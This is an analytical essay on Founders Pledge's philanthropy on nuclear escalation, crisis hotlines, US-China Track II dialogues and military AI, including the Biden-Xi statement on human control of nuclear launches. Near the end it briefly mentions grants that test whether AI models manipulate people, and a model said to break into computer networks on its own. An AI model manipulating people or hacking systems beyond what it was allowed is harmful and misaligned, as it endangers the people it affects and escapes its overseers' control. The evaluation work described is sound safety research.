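Most of this work is research meant to influence governments. Ruhl's model for it is the American programme that helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Two foundations spent perhaps $10 million on the studies and expert advice behind the programme, and the government later spent over $5 billion on it. If the foundations deserve 10% of the credit, they moved $50 of public money for each dollar they spent. The 10% is arbitrary, and the senators behind the law were already considering action. Ruhl also chose a famous success, and a fair average would include the many policy grants that changed nothing.

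### Objections to planning for a limited war

A commenter on the Forum version of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* argued that Ruhl had overstated the neglect by counting only past spending. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of a full-scale nuclear war, and the world would respond by spending $1 trillion, then expected spending after first use is $1 billion a year. Even if money spent in advance does 30 times as much good, that is worth about $33 million a year now, roughly what philanthropists spend on prevention.

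Ruhl replied that a nuclear war could be over before any funder had time to act, and that it might wipe out funders' investments. New foods and changes in nuclear policy take years. Less than $10 million could shape the whole field today, but after a catastrophe the same sum would be negligible next to government relief budgets. Another commenter thought that acting early was probably thousands of times more valuable, and infinitely more for some measures, since nobody can set up a crisis line between Washington and Moscow while the two are firing nuclear weapons at each other.

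At an advantage of 1,000, the future trillion is worth about $1 million a year now. That is similar to current philanthropic spending on this work, so the 30-to-1 ratio would fall to about 15 to 1. The objection is strongest for food relief, which governments would certainly pay for if they still could, and weak for measures that must work in the first hours.

A more serious worry is that planning for a limited nuclear war makes one seem acceptable. Jeffrey Lewis, who reviewed a draft, recalled that the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's enthusiasm for civil defence was part of a way of thinking that seemed to drive the arms race. But Lewis added that people could do such work with integrity. Ruhl accepts the concern but points out that wars can begin by accident, whatever leaders think of their chances. He also suggests that civil defence might deter an attacker by making the effects of a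 strike less certain. A commenter objected that uncertainty is a standard explanation for why wars start.

The formula above gives a rough test. If planning cut the chance of escalation by 10%, it would save lives on balance unless it raised the chance of first use by more than about 11%. This ignores deaths in wars that stayed small. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. Quiet research on communication between enemies seems unlikely to make leaders much bolder, while a large public programme of shelters and missile defence might.

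Escalation may also be impossible to control. Ruhl answers that nobody knows, and that research showing limits to be hopeless would itself be useful to donors. But a reader of the February report pointed out that the plan would fail if philanthropists could not affect escalation, even if escalation were not certain. This is plausible because a few leaders make the decisions in wartime, under extreme pressure. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest problem, and hoped that some easy gains remained because the area had been neglected.

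According to research by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel that Ruhl cites, Chinese experts doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. This makes China reluctant to use nuclear weapons first, but it also means that an American strike intended to be limited could provoke a much larger response than Washington expected. Ruhl's proposal to study Chinese views is therefore among his most useful, because a plan to limit a nuclear war has little value if only one side believes it can work.

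### Why hotlines fail

Enemies who want to stop a war need a way to tell each other. The economist Thomas Schelling, who suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958, explained that two sides may both want to stop but have no obvious point at which to do so. "No nuclear weapons" is a clear limit, but after one side breaks it, there may be no equally clear limit before catastrophe. If the two sides can talk, they can agree on an arbitrary one.

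The Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 showed how bad the existing channels were. Soviet diplomats in Washington sent telegrams home by Western Union messenger, and Khrushchev once replied to Kennedy over Radio Moscow because it was faster. The hotline opened the next year as a teletype link, not a telephone, and in 1965 a Finnish farmer cut the cable while ploughing.

In *Call me, maybe?* (January 2023), Ruhl reviewed the record of crisis lines and found surprisingly little evidence that they work. During the Six Day War of 1967, about 86% of the messages on the line between Washington and Moscow were attempts to manage the crisis and about 5% were threats, but this does not show what would have happened without the line. In December 1984, the Soviet Union reportedly used the line to warn that a missile had gone off course towards Hamburg. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan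 in March 2022, the two governments reportedly did not use their own crisis line.

In peacetime, leaders have many ways to reach each other besides hotlines. Donald Trump, for example, gave Kim Jong Un a phone number. A hotline would be most valuable after a nuclear attack had knocked out ordinary communications, but existing hotlines, which combine Cold War equipment with newer technology, might not survive the attack. A cyberattack or the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion could disable them.

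A working crisis line can also go unanswered. The United States and China set up a link between their presidents in 1997. In 2001, an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after an encounter with Chinese fighters. American officials tried repeatedly to get through, but China's leaders did not respond. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". Kurt Campbell, who coordinated policy on the region for President Biden, later complained of hotlines ringing in empty rooms.

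One commenter on the report suggested that governments sometimes leave a hotline unanswered because they are refusing to talk in order to make a point. Regular contact between mid-level officials could then do more good, because they can explain what a leader's public statement meant while the leaders are not speaking. Donors can pay for meetings that build these contacts, though they cannot install a hotline between two governments.

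Ruhl thought that new hotlines would add little, since the most dangerous pairs of rivals already had them. He advised donors to find out first whether hotlines help and why China does not answer, and only then to fund equipment that could survive a nuclear war. That order makes sense, because such equipment is useless if nobody answers. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military communications, but progress was slow over the following months.

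### A hotline for AI incidents

In a June 2024 article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Ruhl proposed a hotline between the United States and China for incidents involving AI. He argued that the most advanced civilian models could also cause catastrophes, citing a statement to that effect by leading AI scientists who had met in Beijing. He concluded that governments needed a way to respond to and contain an incident if prevention failed, the same reasoning as in his nuclear work.

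He proposed a new line even though he had found that new lines had little value. AI does create a need that a link between presidents meets badly. If an autonomous drone fired on a Chinese ship, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Washington could call to explain that the drone had malfunctioned. But a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to say the same thing, so Washington would need to offer evidence, such as grounding similar drones or sharing technical records. Providing that evidence requires specialists on both ends who have agreed in advance on what to send.

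If an incident involved a civilian model, the company that built it might know about the problem long before its government did, so a hotline would depend on domestic rules that made companies report quickly. It would also depend on China answering. Ruhl advised in 2023 that talks about why earlier calls went unanswered should come before a new line, and that advice still applies.

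## The grants and what came of them

Most of the money that followed Ruhl's reports on war went to research groups and unofficial talks between rival powers, because donors can fund both without waiting for a government to act. The table lists the grants most closely related to military AI and nuclear war, and who paid for them. The largest, to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, did not come from the GCR Fund.

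| Recipient and purpose | Date | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, launch | 2022 | $1.86 million | Probably members or outside donors |
| Pacific Forum, US-China nuclear talks | September 2023 | $200,000 | Outside donors, on advice |
| Carnegie Endowment, "Averting Armageddon" | January 2024 | $2.504 million | Outside donors, on advice |
| INHR, US-China talks on AI and biological risks | By May 2024 | €115,000 | GCR Fund |
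| Brookings Institution, US-China talks on military AI | By July 2024 | $100,000 | GCR Fund |
| National Academies, conclave on unofficial talks | 2024 | $429,000 | GCR Fund |
| James Martin Center and American Enterprise Institute, ending a nuclear war | 2025 | $400,000 | GCR Fund |
| Pacific Forum, US-China-Russia talks | 2025 | $250,000 | GCR Fund |
| INHR, further US-China talks on AI | 2025 | $200,000 | GCR Fund |
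| Brookings and Hoover Institutions, briefings on AI talks | 2025 | $50,000 | GCR Fund |

Who paid for the Berkeley grant is an inference from Founders Pledge's totals, which imply that the Fund granted only about $1.9 million before 2025. That is too little to cover both the whole Berkeley grant and the Fund's other grants from those years.

### Research on military AI and escalation

The Berkeley grant follows most directly from the 2022 report. The lab planned to study AI in NC3, other threats to strategic stability, and confidence-building measures, according to Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*. Scholars there had already worked with the State Department's arms control bureau on AI in NC3. Founders Pledge also valued the lab's independence. Its head, Andrew Reddie, had criticised policymakers for exaggerating the race to build hypersonic missiles, and a centre that depends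 on government funding might hesitate to make that criticism.

Most of the results that Founders Pledge later highlighted are on useful subjects but don't help much with Ruhl's original question of whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, in early 2024 the lab presented the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI companies evade American export controls on advanced chips. The lab also published work on gaps in the governance of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Ruhl joined the lab's external advisory board to help keep it to its mission. This gave Founders Pledge a close view of the work but made it a less independent judge of the results.

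"Averting Armageddon" grew out of the 2023 guide to nuclear risk. Yang, in *10 of Founders Pledge’s Biggest Grants*, describes it as a three-year project to find and promote ways of stopping a limited nuclear exchange from becoming a much larger one, which also included talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts. Yang gives its aims but no results, which is unsurprising because the project was only about halfway through. There is a fairly good case that the money made a difference to the project itself. The only comparable grant in Giving What We Can's *Grant to the Nuclear Policy Program* is $52,000 from another donor fund, for workshops on escalation at the same institution. Donors advised by Founders Pledge gave almost 50 times as much.

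The 2025 project addressed the neglected problem of how to end a nuclear war. Jeffrey Lewis worked on it with Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Her involvement fits Ruhl's advice to include institutions that Republican administrations listen to. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes a one-year programme on wartime communications, "dead hand" systems and the possible effects of AI agents and AI-enabled negotiation. A dead-hand system is meant to retaliate even if an attack has killed a country's leaders. It could wreck a ceasefire by firing after both governments had agreed to stop, so negotiators would need a reliable way to switch it off.

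According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the grant supported a community of experts who explored how enemies might negotiate after nuclear attacks on civilians. That describes an activity. A useful result would be a specific change to a command system, or a negotiation plan that officials had adopted or at least rehearsed.

Founders Pledge chose some of these recipients from its own advisers. Lewis had reviewed Ruhl's nuclear guide, and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment had told Ruhl how little money the work received. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field, but some of the experts who confirmed the funding gap worked at institutions that later received money to fill it.

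### How unofficial talks might change policy

The argument for funding talks starts from Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, which says that competition between great powers speeds up dangerous technologies and may raise the risk of war, accidents and proliferation. The report calls tractability "the biggest concern", because states have strong incentives to compete and people inside them have incentives to encourage competition.

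A donor cannot remove those incentives, but some races begin with a mistaken belief about a rival's strength. In the 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate showed that the Soviets had only four such missiles when the rush began, compared with about 40 American ones. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* uses this case to argue for Track II dialogues, which might correct such errors sooner.

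Better information could also speed up a race if one side learned that the other really was ahead. Founders Pledge answers that a government without that information will prepare for the worst case anyway, which is a good reply unless the worst case is true.

In Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Ruhl explained how talks could influence governments. Participants can exchange information, solve technical problems for busy diplomats, and become experts whom governments later hire. They can do preparatory work for official negotiations and keep contact going when a new administration ends them. They can alert officials to a neglected danger or carry messages in a crisis.

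Most of these routes depend on what participants do after the meeting. Each side expects the other's experts to brief their government, and even expects spies to attend. A participant in the INHR talks told the news site DefenseScoop that a report sent through Chinese intelligence was simply a faster way to deliver the message. Officials can also ask a participant to suggest an idea that they would be embarrassed to propose themselves. If the other side rejects it, their government has not officially made an offer.

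The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, show how experts can solve a technical problem. Talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled because the Soviets objected to inspectors on their territory. Pugwash participants suggested sealed seismic detectors that could tell a test from an earthquake. The governments never used the detectors, but the proposal helped advance the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

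Ruhl thinks the strongest argument for talks is that they can put a danger on several governments' agendas at once. Western donors can rarely pay for policy advocacy inside China, but they can invite influential Chinese experts to a meeting. Power in China is also highly centralised, so an idea that reaches the top may have wide influence, as some did in the Soviet Union. Ruhl admits he does not know how well the Soviet comparison holds.

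A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. Ruhl defends spending some of this on good hotels and subsidised drinks because Chinese participants often read out official positions during the formal talks and speak more freely afterwards.

His best recent example of a crisis message comes from 2020, when parts of the Chinese military feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former policymaker who was then at the Pentagon told him that Chinese officials first raised the fear through unofficial dialogues. The warning reached senior American defence officials, who called their Chinese counterparts to deny any such plan. If the account is right, the exchange could justify many years of spending on talks, but the only source for the part about the dialogues is a single anonymous interview.

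There is little wider evidence that unofficial talks help. A statistical study by Tobias Böhmelt suggests that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts accompany it. Ruhl gives this little weight because rivals who are already close to a deal may be readier to hold both kinds of talks, so the talks may not cause the success. He also warns that organisers tend to promote their own achievements.

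Talks can also do harm if one side uses them to spread false claims about its strength or if they interfere with official diplomacy. Ruhl therefore advises funders to choose organisers who demand evidence and exclude certain sensitive topics.

Each grant is more likely to matter because the field is small. Philanthropists spend perhaps $1 million to $4 million a year on unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. The Fund's six dialogue grants in 2025 came to about $930,000, or between about a quarter and nearly all of that.

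### The nuclear talks and the conclave

The clearest result of any grant in the table is that the Pacific Forum's talks took place. The forum, a policy institute that organises such talks, used the $200,000 from outside donors to restart the only Track II dialogue between the United States and China devoted to strategic nuclear issues. The participants met in person for the first time in five years. Other funders had evidently let the talks lapse, so they probably would not have restarted without the grant.

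The results of the talks are less certain. Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to a Reuters report that Ruhl cites. Such an assurance is easy to give, so it is useful mainly if American analysts can compare it with Chinese deployments and with what Chinese experts say elsewhere. The 2025 grant added a three-way dialogue that includes Russia, which matches Ruhl's interest in deterrence among three nuclear powers.

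Analysts cannot compare claims across dialogues unless the organisers talk to each other, and in 2024 they rarely did. The Fund helped design a conclave with the US National Academy of Sciences to address this. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* explains that leading Chinese AI experts were receiving invitations to several dialogues on similar subjects, while nobody covered other important topics. The conclave was to bring organisers together twice a year with funders and officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. They would share what they had learned without breaking the confidentiality of each dialogue.

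Founders Pledge says the conclave has since attracted other funders. That is a good sign, because it suggests that people with no stake in the original idea also found it worth funding. Evidence of whether it works would include which dialogues merged, changed topic or closed as a result.

### The Biden-Xi statement and the American law

Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation in the Brookings dialogue on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the two sides had agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. He was proud that Presidents Biden and Xi had then endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, credited a glossary of AI terms that the participants had written. Congress passed a law on human control of nuclear launches a few weeks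 after the presidents met.

The order of events is:

- October 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua hold their first round.
- November 2023: the White House already wants to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China, according to an expert in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).
- 2024: the two governments hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
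- August 2024: Brookings and Tsinghua publish the glossary.
- September 2024: at a summit in Seoul, China declines to sign a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons that 60 countries adopt, as reported in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi issue their statement in Lima.
- 23 December 2024: the American law takes effect.

The timing fits the claim, but fits other explanations equally well. The White House was interested in the subject nine months before the glossary came out, and the governments had their own channel. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats the statement as the main achievement of the official talks. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, declined to speak for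 Beijing when asked why China had changed its position since Seoul. The wording may be part of the reason, since the Seoul text covered "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covered only the decision to use them.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The short statement has no means of verification and puts no limits on AI in early warning or in advice to leaders, where Ruhl and others saw much of the danger. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* acknowledges that it was not a formal agreement. Sullivan said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, and presented the statement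 as a first step towards the two countries reducing nuclear risks together.

The American law is also weaker than its publicity suggests. Section 1638 of the annual defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty or reporting duty. It also describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks.

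The advocacy group Encode has a more direct claim to credit for the law than any dialogue does. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says it worked with the armed services committees and led a coalition of former officials and arms control experts. It thanks three members of Congress and does not mention talks with China. Encode has an interest in claiming credit, but lobbying Congress is a far more obvious way to get a clause into a defence bill than meeting Chinese experts.

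Even if the Brookings dialogue influenced the presidents, Founders Pledge could claim only a small part of the credit. The dialogue began with Minderoo's support three years before the GCR Fund existed, and had held 11 rounds by January 2025. At Ruhl's figure for the usual cost of a session, those rounds would have cost $1.1 million to $3.3 million, so the Fund's $100,000 was between 3% and 9% of the total. The later grant to Brookings and Hoover came after the statement, so it cannot have contributed. INHR's talks concerned AI and biological risks.

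Better evidence could still emerge, for example if an official from either government confirmed that the wording came from the dialogue, or that a briefing by its participants changed the Chinese position between September and November. Crediting Founders Pledge would also require knowing what its $100,000 paid for and whether Minderoo would have covered the cost anyway.

The dialogue better supports a more modest claim, that unofficial talks can survive a change of government. In April 2025 the new Trump administration had not said whether official AI talks would continue. The Brookings dialogue was still running in July 2026, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) expected an official dialogue that September.

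### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Founders Pledge also tried to bring other donors into the field. In April 2025 it helped launch the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy and the foundation PAX sapiens. The funders planned to distribute $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. An anonymous donor joined them, and each funder kept control of its own grants, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*.

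The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers made its first 12 awards, worth $5.44 million, in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists Founders Pledge as a supporter of only one, a $440,000 project by the mediation group Inter Mediate on crisis channels between nuclear rivals. Founders Pledge paid about $40,000 of that, or 0.7% of the round. It may have helped in other ways, since all consortium members assess the proposals.

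The choice of projects is a better sign for Ruhl's ideas. New America, a Washington think tank, received $650,000 to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails. Perry World House received $385,000 for work on confidence-building measures between the United States and China, including on risks from emerging technologies. Larger funders now pay for subjects that Ruhl called neglected, though Perry World House had worked on such questions before he wrote about them.

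Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (April 2026) offered grants of $50,000 to $1 million, with decisions scheduled for late autumn or winter. It gives low priority to meetings whose organisers cannot specify how they will produce measurable changes, which would be hard to do for several of the dialogues in the table.

### From nuclear risk towards frontier AI

By the end of 2025 the GCR Fund had received $10.9 million and granted $3.6 million. In 2025 alone it received $8.3 million and granted $1.7 million, and it still held about $7.5 million in early December. Ruhl's research also led to grants that do not appear in the Fund's accounts. The Berkeley and Carnegie Endowment grants together came to $4.4 million, more than all the Fund's grants combined.

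The balance between subjects was already changing in 2025. About $690,000 of that year's grants went to nuclear projects: the work on ending a war, the three-way talks and Inter Mediate. The rest, about $990,000, went to AI, including its overlap with biology. None of the ten grants was mainly about autonomous weapons.

Founders Pledge's grants in the first half of 2026 went further in the same direction. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, none of which concerns weapons or nuclear war. They were worth almost $1.2 million, of which members paid $200,000 directly. The largest, $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI, funds tests of whether AI models will manipulate people. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for similar work. The European Union's AI Office needed such tests before its enforcement powers began in August. The other grants support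 a common format for test results, coordination among about 130 AI and biosecurity organisations, and a campaign to protect Britain's AI safety institutions.

New money went to these AI grants, but nuclear work did not necessarily lose any. The Fund had enough in reserve to pay for both, and Founders Pledge still lists nuclear risk and confidence-building measures for military AI among its priorities. It justified the AI grants as urgent because Anthropic's Claude Mythos could break into computer networks on its own and regulators had a deadline. That may well justify the choice, but it differs from Ruhl's argument in 2022, when he recommended military AI to donors because so few others were paying attention to it.
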